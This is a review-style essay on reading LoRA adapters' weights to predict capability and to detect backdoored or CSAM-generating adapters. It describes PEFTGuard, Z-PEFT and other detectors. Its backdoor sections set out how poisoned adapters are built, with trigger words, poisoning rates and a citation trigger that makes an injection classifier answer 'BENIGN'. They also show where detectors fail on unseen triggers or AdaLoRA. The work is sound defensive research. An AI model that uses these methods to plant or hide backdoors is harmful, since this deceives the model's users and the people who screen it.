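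The emotion test was the hardest. Each of its 20,000 adapters for a Llama language model was trained on one short text, and the network had to identify which of 28 emotions the text expressed. W2T's AUROC of 0.613 was above chance, and no other method's clearly was. But W2T was too inaccurate to be of much use to a hub. Its F1 score, which rewards finding the right adapters without flagging others and has a maximum of 100%, averaged 5.7% across the emotions. One text is very little training data, so the test mainly shows how faint a trace training can leave, and is weaker evidence about adapters with a substantial training set.

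Han and colleagues also list a few attributes on which W2T beat image-recognition models, but warn that the results are not directly comparable. For "wearing a necklace", W2T scored 96.4% and the best image model 89.0%. W2T's label is positive only if the person wears a necklace in most of the 21 photos, which is probably so rare that always answering "no" would score about as well.

In this test, the networks predict an adapter's accuracy. Han and colleagues trained 10,000 Llama adapters on the whole training set of ARC-Easy, the easier companion to ARC-Challenge, and varied only settings such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. W2T's predictions had the smallest average error, but GLNet ranked the adapters almost as well. The agreement between predicted and true rankings, where 100% is perfect, was 95.4% for W2T, 94.2% for GLNet, and 71 to 75% for the raw-weight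 networks. GLNet's main weakness was a few predictions that were far off.

The small errors are only modestly impressive. Even the worst network was off by just 1.3 points on average, so most of the adapters probably had similar accuracy. In Putterman and colleagues' version of this test, singular values alone were nearly enough to predict accuracy, and much of W2T's success may also come from estimating how strongly each adapter was trained.

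The result is only narrowly relevant to capability. When all the adapters share a base model, predicting an adapter's accuracy also predicts its gain over that model, but W2T ranked adapters that Han and colleagues had already trained for one task. On a hub, a method would need to identify which of thousands of unlabelled adapters improve a model at some task, when most of them were made for something else.

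**Finding similar adapters.** The retrieval test comes closer to that situation because it mixes adapters trained for different tasks. The pool contained 1,296 adapters in four groups of roughly equal size, trained on ARC-Challenge, yes-or-no reading questions (BoolQ), school mathematics (GSM8K) and short Python programs (MBPP). Han and colleagues then trained query adapters, each on between 1 and 256 examples from one of the tasks, and ranked the pool by how similar each adapter's embedding was to the query's. A result counted as correct if it had been trained on the same task as the query. They had trained W2T only to predict accuracy on ARC-Easy, not to tell tasks apart.

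NDCG@10 scores the first ten results, with more credit for correct ones near the top. If all ten are correct, the score is 100. A random order would score about 25, since about a quarter of the pool is correct for any query. W2T was almost perfect on ARC-Challenge and strong on MBPP, but its 25.0 on GSM8K is no better than a random order. Comparing the raw weights without a trained network scored 33.4 on GSM8K. Han and colleagues suggest that the mathematics adapters differed too much from the ones W2T had learned from. This explanation fits the result for ARC-Challenge, the task closest to ARC-Easy, but not the one for MBPP, since writing Python has little in common with answering science questions.

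The scores for individual tasks are also uncertain. W2T's average over the four tasks, 65.7, is identical to the average Han and colleagues report for query adapters trained on 64 examples, so each task's score seems to be based on only 25 queries. The average was 42.8 for query adapters trained on one example and 72.0 for those trained on 256.

Like the attribute tests, retrieval concerns training data, because a result counts as correct whenever it was trained on the same dataset as the query adapter. An adapter trained badly on GSM8K would be a correct result for a GSM8K query even if it left the model no better at mathematics.

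## How well do weight-only classifiers find adapters with hidden backdoors?

W2T's retrieval test mixed adapters trained on four different datasets. Finding a backdoor requires a finer distinction, because an attacker usually poisons an ordinary training set by altering only a small part of it. For example, an attacker might insert the same odd sentence, called the trigger, into some film reviews and label all of those reviews "positive". An adapter trained on this data classifies normal reviews correctly but labels any review containing the trigger positive.

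Ordinary accuracy tests do not reveal such a backdoor. In *PEFTGuard*, Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024) trained harmless adapters that classified 97.0% of film reviews correctly, and backdoored ones that classified 96.0 to 97.3% correctly, depending on the kind of trigger. When the trigger was present, the backdoored adapters gave the answer the attacker chose 94 to 99.8% of the time.

### PEFTGuard and its 13,300 adapters

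These adapters belong to PADBench, a collection that Sun and colleagues built to train and test their detector, PEFTGuard. It contains 13,300 adapters, 7,400 of them backdoored. About 70% attach to Llama-2-7B, a language model with seven billion weights. The rest are for six other language models, an image classifier and a model that takes both pictures and text. Poisoned examples made up 5% of each backdoored adapter's training data. The attacker's chosen output was a fixed word or label for tasks with short answers, and toxic text for general chat. For film reviews and news articles, Sun and colleagues used four kinds of trigger:

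| Attack | Trigger |
|---|---|
| RIPPLES | A rare word such as "cf" or "mn", at a random place in the text |
| InsertSent | One fixed sentence about watching a film with friends |
| Syntactic | A particular sentence structure, into which a program rewrites the text |
| StyleBkd | Biblical style, into which a language model rewrites the text |

PEFTGuard computes the update matrix BA for the query and value matrices in each attention layer and stacks the results. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers, so the stack has 64 matrices of 4096 by 4096, or more than a billion numbers. Computing BA removes the GL(r) symmetry and gives adapters of every rank the same shape.

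An ordinary first layer would need far too many weights to take in this stack, so PEFTGuard starts with a convolution, which applies small learned filters across the tables and produces a much smaller summary. Ordinary layers then use the summary to classify the adapter as harmless or backdoored. The convolution probably serves mainly to shrink the input, because neighbouring rows of a weight matrix are not related the way neighbouring pixels in an image are. Fixed rules for shrinking it did worse than the learned filters. When Sun and colleagues replaced the convolution with a rule that averages each region, accuracy on one news test fell from 98% to 50%, and a rule that keeps each region's largest value gave 89%.

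In most settings, Sun and colleagues trained a new classifier on 400 adapters, including 40 for tuning, and tested it on 100 others. On Llama-2-7B, the classifiers were 98.3 to 100% accurate across five datasets and all triggers. They did equally well on the other language models, and reached 97% in a test with only 100 training adapters.

Earlier detectors run the suspect model. MNTD, for example, feeds it a set of queries, records its internal state and passes this to a meta-classifier. T-Miner generates text that may contain the trigger, AttenTD looks for unusual attention patterns when it inserts candidate words, and PICCOLO looks for words to which the model is oddly sensitive. Sun and colleagues compared them on a film-review task and a general instruction-following task:

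| Detector | Film reviews | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|
| T-Miner | 50% | not applicable |
| AttenTD | 50% | not applicable |
| PICCOLO | 76% | not applicable |
| MNTD | 88% | 51% |
| PEFTGuard | 99% | 100% |

The film-review comparison is a little unfair to the older methods. Sun and colleagues note that T-Miner's designers built it for an older type of network, and that AttenTD tries single words as triggers, although the trigger here was a sentence. The instruction-following result is more informative. MNTD was the only older method that could handle free text, and it did no better than guessing on a test set where half the adapters were harmless.

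### Transfer to unfamiliar adapters

A detector on a hub would meet triggers that its makers had never seen. To imitate this, Sun and colleagues trained PEFTGuard on news adapters with one kind of trigger and tested it on the others. Each cell gives the accuracy and the AUROC:

| Tested on | Trained on InsertSent | Trained on RIPPLES | Trained on Syntactic | Trained on StyleBkd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
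| InsertSent | 98% / 0.996 | 50% / 0.670 | 61% / 0.845 | 50% / 0.718 |
| RIPPLES | 54% / 0.851 | 100% / 1.000 | 57% / 0.828 | 50% / 0.795 |
| Syntactic | 54% / 0.892 | 50% / 0.722 | 99% / 0.998 | 50% / 0.849 |
| StyleBkd | 64% / 0.965 | 50% / 0.662 | 95% / 0.986 | 100% / 1.000 |

Accuracy on an unfamiliar trigger was 50 to 64% in 11 of the 12 cases. All four triggers share the same harmless news adapters, which the classifiers recognised almost perfectly, so an accuracy of 50% almost certainly means the classifier missed every unfamiliar backdoor.

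The AUROCs are much better than the accuracies. Unfamiliar backdoored adapters usually scored higher than harmless ones, but below the threshold that had worked for the familiar trigger. Lowering the threshold would catch many of them, but someone without examples of the new attack doesn't know how far to lower it.

Training on three kinds of trigger together helped. Sun and colleagues also used contrastive learning, which trains the network to place adapters of the same class close together, and averaged the weights of three trained networks. The resulting classifier was 90 to 95% accurate on the fourth, unseen trigger, with AUROCs of 0.922 to 0.993. Accuracy depended heavily on the training recipe. With Syntactic as the unseen trigger, training without the averaging step gave an AUROC of 0.972 but an accuracy of only 68%. Sun and colleagues compared recipes on this supposedly unseen trigger,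 so their final 91% accuracy for it may be slightly optimistic.

A classifier trained on rank-256 adapters was 96 to 100% accurate on adapters with ranks from 8 to 2048. It was also at least 99% accurate on three variants of LoRA: QLoRA, which compresses the base model during training; LoRA+, which gives B a higher learning rate than A; and DoRA, which handles the size and direction of the weights separately.

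The classifier failed on AdaLoRA, which stores each update in a form like its SVD and adjusts the rank during training. The classifier's accuracy was 50% and its AUROC was 0.000, meaning that every backdoored adapter scored below every harmless one. The weights differed clearly between the two classes, but in the opposite direction from the one the classifier had learned. *Z-PEFT* (Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar reversal with its own detector, which scored 0.26 on AdaLoRA after training on the other variants.

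On the same poisoned chat data, ordinary LoRA produced backdoors that worked 92.6% of the time, while AdaLoRA's worked only 11.2% of the time. Yet a PEFTGuard classifier trained on AdaLoRA adapters separated the poisoned ones from the harmless ones without error, so it must have detected training on poisoned data, whether or not the backdoor worked. Sun and colleagues included weak backdoors on purpose, arguing that even an occasional toxic reply is a risk. But in the terms used earlier, the classifier's result is a claim about training data, and a hub would still have to test an adapter to find out what it does.

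### Twenty numbers from one layer

PEFTGuard needs the full update matrices. According to Pitzalis and colleagues, each rank-256 adapter takes up about 4 gigabytes in this form. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, instead reduce an adapter to 20 numbers. They take the four attention matrices of a single layer, the 21st, and calculate five statistics for each:

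- **Largest singular value:** σ₁, the strength of the strongest direction.
- **Norm:** the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, which measures the size of the whole update.
- **Concentration:** σ₁ divided by the sum of the singular values.
- **Entropy:** −Σ p log p, where each p is one singular value divided by their sum. It is zero if all the strength is in one direction and highest if the strength is spread evenly.
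- **Kurtosis:** a measure of how far a few entries of the update matrix stand out from the rest.

The norm says nothing about how an update's strength is distributed, as two rank-two updates of the same size show:

| | Strengths 5 and 1 | Strengths 3.61 and 3.61 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value | 5 | 3.61 |
| Norm | 5.10 | 5.10 |
| Concentration | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Entropy | 0.45 | 0.69 |

The classifier is a logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds. It multiplies each of the 20 numbers by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1.

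Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues trained one classifier for each of three small language models, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B. For each model they used 400 harmless adapters, 50 from each of eight datasets covering areas such as general instructions, mathematics and code, and 100 poisoned adapters. The trigger was the rare word "cf" in half of the poisoned adapters and the phrase "Important update:" in the other half. Poisoned examples made up 1, 3 or 5% of each poisoned adapter's training data. They used a fifth of the 500 adapters to set the threshold. On 50 new harmless and 50 new poisoned adapters, none of the three classifiers made an error, but 50 harmless adapters are too few to estimate the low false-positive rate that a hub would need.

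The new poisoned adapters had the same two triggers and the same range of poisoning rates as the old ones, so the test measures whether the classifier recognises more adapters made by the same recipe. This is a narrower test than the word "unseen" suggests.

In one of the models, the backdoor itself could partly be read from the weights. An adapter trained to reply "HACKED" should have an output direction that points towards that word. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues converted the strongest direction of one Llama attention matrix into a ranked list of words and looked for words of this kind in the top 20, counting an absent word as 21st. The average position was 21.0 for harmless adapters, 20.4 at 1% poisoning, 9.6 at 3% and 4.8 at 5%. At 1%, such words almost never appeared in the top 20, yet the classifiers still caught every poisoned adapter in the test, so they must have used other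 signs as well.

Pitzalis and colleagues tested an earlier version of this detector, which summarises layer 21 in five numbers, on the news adapters in PADBench. When they trained it on three kinds of trigger and tested it on the fourth, its average AUROC was 0.47. It did little better on triggers it had been trained on, with AUROCs of 0.45 for RIPPLES, 0.41 for Syntactic and 0.64 for StyleBkd, so unfamiliar triggers alone don't explain the poor results. One likely reason is that the adapters in PADBench change all 32 layers, whereas the standard adapters of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues have their LoRA matrices at layer 21, the layer the detector uses. The 20-number version might do better, but PADBench mostly covers only two of the four attention matrices it needs.

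Pitzalis and colleagues' Z-PEFT detector keeps more detail. Each attention matrix is divided into heads, 32 in Llama-2-7B. Z-PEFT calculates 16 statistics for every head in every layer, and it also ends in a logistic regression. In the same test on a fourth, unseen trigger, its average AUROC was 0.943, compared with 0.840 for PEFTGuard. However, Pitzalis and colleagues stopped training PEFTGuard after 24 hours, when it had made almost three passes through the data. The recipe that Sun and colleagues used for unseen triggers averaged about 0.96 on the same four attacks, so it isn't clear which detector is better.

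### A detector based on size

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also tested each statistic alone, and the size of the update was the least useful. The norm had an average AUROC of 0.57 to 0.61, depending on the base model, and the largest singular value 0.62 to 0.65. Concentration scored 0.75 to 0.83, entropy 0.75 to 0.82 and kurtosis 0.79 to 0.98. These figures slightly overstate how well weak statistics work, because each AUROC is calculated in whichever direction gives the higher score, so even an uninformative statistic scores a little above 0.5.

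Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Lelle trained adapters to label prompts as "INJECTION" (an attempt to manipulate a language model) or "BENIGN". The backdoored adapters label any prompt as benign if it begins with a certain citation of an internet standard. The base model was Qwen2.5-1.5B, and each adapter changed 196 matrices, including those in the feed-forward layer after each attention layer.

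Lelle divided the norm of each update matrix by the square root of its number of entries, then measured how much the 196 results varied within an adapter. This variation perfectly separated 30 poisoned adapters from four clean ones. The average norm had an AUROC of 0.983, while several measures of concentration scored only 0.52 to 0.64. But entropy, which also measures concentration, scored 0.917 in the feed-forward layers, where poisoned adapters were more concentrated. Lelle therefore goes too far in concluding that the results decisively reject the idea that a backdoor appears as a dominant singular direction.

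The separation was also narrow: the lowest poisoned adapter was only about 1% above the highest clean one. With four clean adapters, a single false alarm would mean a false-positive rate of 25%.

It disappeared when Lelle repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, a larger model from the same family. With four clean adapters and 19 poisoned ones, the same number had an AUROC of 0.645, and the best of the 19 statistics Lelle tried reached 0.697. The random seed, which determined the starting values, the order of the examples and which examples were poisoned, now mattered more than the poisoning. At the same level of poisoning, adapters with different seeds differed by up to 6.4 millionths, while adapters with the same seed differed by at most 2.7 millionths across all levels.

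On Llama-3.2-1B, the variation in norms scored 0.56, but the average norm separated clean from poisoned adapters perfectly. Lelle had only three of each for this test. A statistic unrelated to poisoning would separate three from three perfectly, in one direction or the other, one time in ten by chance, so some perfect scores among 19 statistics are weak evidence.

Thresholds did not carry over between ranks either. Poisoned and clean adapters were perfectly separable at each of ranks 8, 16 and 32, but the rank-16 threshold missed every poisoned adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. A detector could correct for this, since the configuration file normally records the rank.

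### Why the useful statistics differ

The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain the conflict:

| | Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues | Lelle |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless adapters | 400, from eight datasets | 4, from one dataset |
| Poisoned adapters | 100, with two triggers | 30, with one trigger |
| Matrices examined | 4, all attention | 196, attention and feed-forward |
| Size of the update | Weak | Almost perfect |
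| Concentration | Fairly strong | Near chance |

Poisoning enlarged Lelle's updates by an average of only about 2 to 3% in the feed-forward layers and 0.4 to 1.4% in the attention layers. A change this small is detectable when the harmless adapters are nearly identical, but harmless adapters for eight kinds of task probably vary in size by much more. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also examined only attention matrices, where poisoning had changed Lelle's updates least.

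The harmless adapters could also explain the results for concentration. Lelle's harmless adapters only had to choose between two words, and the attack made them choose one of those words more often, so it needed no new output. The harmless adapters of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues had to write code and answer open questions, so a rule that always produces the same reply would stand out. No experiment has tested either explanation directly, but both suggest that a statistic's usefulness depends on which harmless adapters the backdoored ones are compared with.

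A classifier may therefore learn how the researchers made the two classes, just as the meta-classifiers of Eilertsen and colleagues could identify the training recipe. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues describe their poisoned adapters by trigger and poisoning rate, but don't say which ordinary data they mixed the poison into. If that data came from only one or two of the eight datasets, the classifier could do well partly by recognising the dataset. PADBench avoids this problem because its harmless and poisoned adapters learn the same tasks.

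The usual training settings are another possible shortcut. Researchers typically build backdoored test models with moderate default settings, according to *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024). The paper reports that the poisoning rate, learning rate and number of passes through the data strongly affect how hard a backdoor is to detect. An attacker has no reason to choose the defaults. The paper proposes also testing detectors on models trained with little poison and a low learning rate, with training stopped as soon as the backdoor works. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues vary the poisoning rate, but assume the attacker does not try to evade their detector.

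The most useful statistics vary even within one collection. Pitzalis and colleagues found that concentration and kurtosis mattered most to Z-PEFT's decisions for the RIPPLES attack, while stable rank was particularly important for AdaLoRA adapters. This is evidence against a single geometric sign shared by all backdoors, but it is compatible with several signs, each reliable for a certain combination of trigger, task and training method. A classifier can learn these signs if its training adapters cover those combinations.

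### Why a backdoor is easier to find than a broad ability

Backdoors suit weight-only methods because they follow a narrow rule. Every poisoned example contains the same trigger and usually calls for the same output, so the corrections to the weights share an input direction and an output direction. The single-direction update grows fastest under these conditions. Pitzalis and colleagues add that a backdoor has to override the model's normal behaviour, which takes a larger change than extending it.

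A broad ability requires different responses in different situations. In the household game ALFWorld, the right command depends on the room, the task and the result of the previous command, so the weight updates from different training examples partly cancel. If the examples share only the format of their commands, an adapter that plays badly could have much the same pattern in its weights as one that plays well.

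Training for a broad ability gives a larger signal than planting a backdoor. Poison makes up a few per cent of a backdoored adapter's training data, while an adapter made for agentic work may be trained only on examples of that work. Its update could be large and easy to tell from that of an adapter trained on poetry, so detecting that an adapter was trained on agent logs may be no harder than detecting a backdoor. Telling whether the training worked is a separate problem. The AdaLoRA adapters in PADBench show that a perfect score on the training data can coexist with a backdoor that mostly fails.

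Labels and comparison adapters are also easier to obtain for backdoors than for agency. A researcher who poisons a dataset knows which adapters to label as poisoned, and can train matching clean ones on the same task. Agency is a matter of degree, so whether an adapter counts as agentic depends on the chosen baseline. An adapter that plays ALFWorld well also has no obvious harmless counterpart. If the comparison adapters come from unrelated tasks, a classifier can succeed by recognising ALFWorld's household vocabulary.

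An uploader could hide agentic behaviour behind a trigger. The payloads in these experiments were fixed words, wrong labels and toxic text, not series of tool calls. A detector trained on them might still pick up the trigger, since the backdoor would still respond to a narrow set of inputs. But its outputs would vary from one step to the next, and output directions were more informative than input directions when Africa and colleagues identified the subjects of image adapters.

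## Can a classifier be trained without examples of the harmful adapter?

The backdoor detectors all learned from examples that researchers made by poisoning training data. Nobody can lawfully make example adapters that produce child sexual abuse material (CSAM), because making one takes illegal images and testing one means trying to create more. The need for a detector is growing. The main US clearinghouse received more than 1.5 million reports of AI-generated CSAM in 2025, up from 67,000 in 2024, according to Zewe's MIT news article *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*.

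In July 2026 Africa and colleagues proposed proxy supervision, which trains a detector only on lawful adapters. A safety team picks a property that the harmful adapters share with some harmless ones, makes adapters that vary in that property, trains a classifier on them and applies it to uploaded adapters. Africa and colleagues chose apparent age. They trained adapters on synthetic faces of children, youths and adults, then trained a classifier to tell the three groups of adapters apart.

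For this to work, the age of the people in an adapter's training images must be detectable from its weights. It must also remain detectable in a CSAM adapter, which combines children with something absent from the classifier's training data. The experiments test the first condition thoroughly but the second only indirectly.

### What the detector reads

The detector computes the leading output direction, u₁, of each update matrix in the cross-attention layers and joins these directions into one list. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, which has 16 such matrices, the list has 12,480 numbers whatever the adapter's rank. A simple classifier, either a logistic regression or a random forest (which combines the votes of many decision trees), then classifies the adapter from this list.

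The main benchmark has 957 adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5, each trained on one subject. Africa and colleagues chose the rank, learning rate and optimiser at random for each adapter. The classifier had to name the kind of subject:

| Kind of subject | Adapters | AUROC against the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | 300 | 0.998 |
| Animal and plant genera | 300 | 0.984 |
| Birds | 100 | 0.945 |
| Scenes | 100 | 0.963 |
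| Objects | 100 | 0.989 |
| Textures | 47 | 0.951 |
| Land cover | 10 | 1.000 |

The average is 0.976, and it fell to 0.50 when Africa and colleagues shuffled the labels. When the classifier had to choose one kind for each adapter, it was right for 76% of them, averaged over the seven kinds, compared with 14% for guessing. Most of its mistakes were between similar kinds of natural image, such as birds and genera.

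The 0.998 for faces measures only how well the classifier tells faces from everything else. To test age, Africa and colleagues trained a separate classifier on the 300 face adapters, and it separated child, youth and adult with an average AUROC of 0.993. All the pictures came from one collection, so differences between collections can't explain the result.

Different subjects evidently produce updates of different sizes, even when the training settings are random. Africa and colleagues also conclude that the direction of an update identifies the subject and its size does not, but their own comparison is weak support for this. The leading output directions scored 0.979 in that test, while the eight largest singular values from each layer, which contain no directions, scored 0.959. The norms alone scored 0.850.

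### Subject, recipe or dataset?

Eilertsen and colleagues' classifiers could identify a network's training recipe more easily than its training images. Africa and colleagues checked whether adapters' leading directions also reveal the recipe by training classifiers to predict it from them. The AUROC was 0.51 for rank, 0.55 for learning rate and 0.43 for the optimiser, so the directions contained almost no trace of any of them. A hub would want a detector that ignores the recipe, but this test covered only three ranks, three learning rates and two closely related optimisers.

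The dataset is a harder problem, because in the benchmark each kind of subject has its own source of pictures, so a classifier could recognise the source instead of the subject. Birds appear in two of the sources, which made it possible to check. With both sources in the training data, the classifier recognised bird adapters with an AUROC of 0.957. When it was trained on one source and tested on birds from the other, the score fell to 0.77 in one direction and 0.85 in the other. The drop suggests that the detector responds to both the subject and the dataset, although Africa and colleagues read the results as proof that it responds only to birds.

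### Adapters that have nothing to do with age

Most uploads have nothing to do with age, so a useful detector must not flag them. Africa and colleagues applied the age classifier to 627 adapters trained on birds, scenes, objects, textures and land cover. Its highest probability for any age group averaged 0.367, barely above the 0.333 expected from guessing among three groups, and never exceeded 0.7. Even with no confident errors in this sample, the true rate could still be about 0.5%, or 500 wrong flags per 100,000 uploads.

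They then tried 100 adapters trained on faces without age labels. The classifier was again never confident, which Africa and colleagues take as a sign that it reacts to age and not to faces in general. But a face has an apparent age even without a label. If each adapter had learned one adult's face, a working age detector should have classified it as adult, and the low confidence would suggest that the classifier recognises age only in adapters made from the same collection as its training data. If the adapters mixed people of different ages, low confidence was correct. The difference matters because a detector that is unsure about all unfamiliar adapters would raise no false alarms on them but would also miss every harmful one.

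A detector that flags whatever looks unusual would need no examples of the harmful adapter. When Africa and colleagues left textures and scenes out of the reference set, novelty scores picked them out (0.96 and 0.92), but for age the score was no better than chance (0.49).

To test whether the detector responds gradually, Africa and colleagues trained 270 adapters on mixtures of child and adult faces, from 10% to 90% child, and scored them with a classifier trained without mixtures. The probability it gave to "child" rose steadily with the share of child pictures (rank correlation 0.94) and passed the midpoint at about 55%. A hub would need a threshold below the midpoint to catch adapters in which children are a minority, and would get more false alarms. The result shows that the classifier can interpolate between two groups it was trained on. Africa and colleagues call this direct evidence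 for proxy supervision, but a CSAM adapter does not lie between a child's face and an adult's, because it adds a different kind of content.

When the adapters produced a given age group only in response to a hidden trigger, a rare made-up word, the average AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.83. It was 0.96 for children but only 0.68 for youths. Africa and colleagues seem to have trained and tested the classifier within the group of 60 triggered adapters. A hub would more likely train its classifier on ordinary adapters, and that classifier might do worse. Leading directions also separated triggered from ordinary adapters perfectly, but the triggered ones had been trained on extra harmless pictures to disguise them, so the classifier may have detected the effect of those pictures.

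### Gaussian probing

Suriyakumar and colleagues took a different route. Their method, Gaussian probing, runs the model but never produces a picture. An image generator of this type starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step until an image remains. Gaussian probing attaches the adapter, starts from m random noise inputs without a prompt, and records the activity H of a middle layer at each of T steps. The adapter's description is the average of all the recordings:

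Φ = (1/mT) Σⱼ Σₜ H⁽ᵗ⁾(νⱼ)

where νⱼ is the j-th noise input. A linear classifier uses Φ to make the prediction. The method has an advantage over reading weights directly, because a change to the weights affects Φ only if the base model is sensitive to it. A weight-only reading has to treat every direction as equally important, or learn from examples which ones matter.

Zewe quotes Suriyakumar as saying that they "never run the model all the way to the end". The paper describes 30 noise-removal steps, a normal number for a full run, so the omitted part appears to be the final conversion into a visible picture. Reading only the weights avoids the legal question of whether a court would treat the unconverted result as an image.

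Unlike Africa and colleagues, Suriyakumar and colleagues tested real CSAM adapters. Organisations authorised to hold them kept them throughout, and the researchers neither possessed nor made any. The classifiers learned from some of these adapters and were tested on the rest, with ordinary and adult-content adapters from Civitai for comparison:

| Base model | CSAM adapters | Missed | Highest miss rate consistent with the result |
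|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 | 0 | 15% |
| SDXL | 34 | 0 | 8% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 74 | 0 | 4% |

The last column is the upper end of a 95% confidence range, calculated from the number of adapters. Zewe describes the method as "100 percent accurate", but that is true only of the CSAM adapters. The method also flagged 4.2% of the ordinary adapters for FLUX and under 1% of those for the two other base models. Suriyakumar and colleagues point out that some of the adult-content adapters it flagged may have been trained on CSAM.

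Classifiers that used the raw weights did much worse on the CSAM adapters, with AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.87. They received each layer's weights randomly compressed to 256 numbers, a much cruder description than the leading output directions. With so few harmful examples, a classifier has little chance of learning which numbers matter.

Suriyakumar and colleagues also tested whether each method recognises content or datasets, using 2,000 adapters they had trained on six ordinary and three adult-content datasets. On two of the three base models, classifiers using raw weights could distinguish two ordinary datasets, or two adult ones. Classifiers using Gaussian probing mostly could not, and separated only ordinary from adult content, which is the distinction that matters. Yet on datasets left out of training, raw weights did better on the same two base models. The researchers attribute this to dataset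 traces, but a classifier cannot recognise a dataset it was not trained on, so raw weights must also contain some signal that generalises.

### Combining the two

Africa and colleagues ran their own version of Gaussian probing on their lawful adapters. The AUROCs were:

| | Seven kinds of subject | Age group | Genus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading output directions | 0.976 | 0.993 | 0.987 |
| Gaussian probing | 0.986 | 0.967 | 0.860 |
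| Both together | 0.993–0.995 | – | – |

Gaussian probing was better on birds, scenes and textures, and the weights were better on faces, genera, objects and land cover. The gain from combining them is clearer when the classifier has to choose one answer. On the 860 adapters with both kinds of data, the average share of correct answers was 74% for the weights, 82% for Gaussian probing, and about 90% for the best combinations. The two methods therefore make partly different mistakes. But combining them loses the main practical advantage of the weights, because every adapter has to be run on a graphics processor.

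The comparison may also be unfair to Gaussian probing, because Africa and colleagues recorded one middle layer, whereas Suriyakumar and colleagues needed several layers to get their best results. Neither comparison tests how a classifier trained only on lawful face adapters would score the real CSAM adapters, which would be the most useful thing to know. The organisations that hold those adapters could run this test without handing them over.

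### What an age proxy leaves out

CSAM combines children with sexual content, and apparent age covers only the first. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) uses a proxy that also combines two concepts, a child wearing glasses. The researchers removed pictures of children from the training data of image generators and tested whether the models could still draw a child wearing glasses. The models could, within at most 12 prompts, partly because image generators can combine concepts they learned separately.

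An age detector alone would flag a harmless adapter for illustrating children's books. A hub could add a second detector for sexual content and flag adapters that trigger both, but Africa and colleagues did not test whether two concepts learned together are both visible in the weights. The leading direction, u₁, contains only the stronger one, as in the earlier example of an update with strengths 5 and 1. Reading the top three directions would recover the weaker component if it were among the three strongest.

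Africa and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They worked only with lawful proxies and say that the results do not guarantee success on CSAM adapters. Each of their adapters had one concept, while real ones may mix several. The method carried over between base models, with AUROCs for age of 0.987 on SDXL and 0.978 on FLUX.1-schnell, but each detector works for only one base model, so each base model needs its own collection of adapters. The collections can be fairly small. On the main benchmark, three adapters of each kind gave an AUROC of 0.87, and 80 of each gave about 0.97.

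### A proxy for agency

Researchers can make adapters that play household games, so they can train a detector for ordinary agency without a proxy. They need a proxy for abilities they would rather not create, such as breaking into computer systems unaided. The lawful proxy would be adapters for harmless multi-step work.

The equivalent of the age axis would be how much the training examples require a model to act on the results of its earlier actions. One group of adapters could learn from complete logs of household games, and another from the same logs with the results shuffled so they no longer help choose the next command. The vocabulary and command format would be identical, so a classifier could not use them to tell the groups apart. Adapters trained on mixtures of the two kinds of log would show whether the classifier's score rises gradually, as it did for age.

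Even with such a collection, agency would probably be harder to detect than a visual subject, because a visual subject calls for much the same output every time, while the right next action in a multi-step task keeps changing.

Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank*, found that training for such tasks spreads the change widely. They trained language models to follow flowcharts for travel booking, technical support and insurance claims. When they let training change all the weights, the average effective rank of the updates was between 761 and 1,026. Effective rank estimates how many directions share an update's strength, and is usually calculated as

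exp(−Σ p log p)

where each p is a squared singular value divided by the sum of all of them. Strengths of 5 and 1 give about 1.2, and two equal strengths give 2. The best possible rank-128 version of these updates would keep only 43 to 51% of their squared strength.

Adapters did worse than full training on all three tasks. Another language model graded them from 1 to 5 for carrying out the procedure correctly:

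| Task | Adapters | Full training |
|---|---|---|
| Travel booking | 2.1–2.5 | 4.1 |
| Technical support | 4.0–4.1 | 4.5 |
| Insurance claims | 1.9–2.1 | 4.5 |

The travel adapters still brought at least 95% of conversations to some conclusion, usually by skipping steps. A classifier that correctly identified their training data would therefore still be wrong about the ability they confer.

The experiment does not show that procedures need a high rank. Full training isn't constrained to make compact changes, and many of the weaker directions may have no effect. The travel adapters also got worse as the rank rose from 32 to 128, although a rank-128 adapter can represent any rank-32 update. The decline must therefore come from the training, for which Dennis and colleagues used a single learning rate.

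Developers also train agents by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts and learns from a reward for success. *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares this with training on worked solutions to mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning concentrated the adapters' updates at every learning rate, which should help a detector that reads the leading direction. At low learning rates it also rotated the singular directions faster, so the leading direction may depend on when training stopped. The update's strength is still spread over several directions. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) reports average effective ranks of 4.7 for a rank-8 adapter and 13.8 for a rank-64 adapter after reinforcement learning on hard mathematics problems.

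Even a rank-one adapter can confer much of a broad ability. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) describes one that was trained on another model's reasoning. On three reasoning tests, it gave a 32-billion-weight Qwen model 73 to 90% of the improvement that full training did. Each of its updates has one output direction, as in the simplified model of an image adapter. For a detector to work, these directions must also be similar across adapters that confer the same ability, which can't be tested with only one adapter.

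## Can a model describe in words what an adapter does?

A classifier detects only the properties it was trained to detect. PEFTGuard, for example, scores adapters for backdoors, but has no label for an adapter that makes a language model flatter its users or favour one government. A reviewer at a hub may not know which properties to check for, so several groups have trained language models to describe an adapter in ordinary words.

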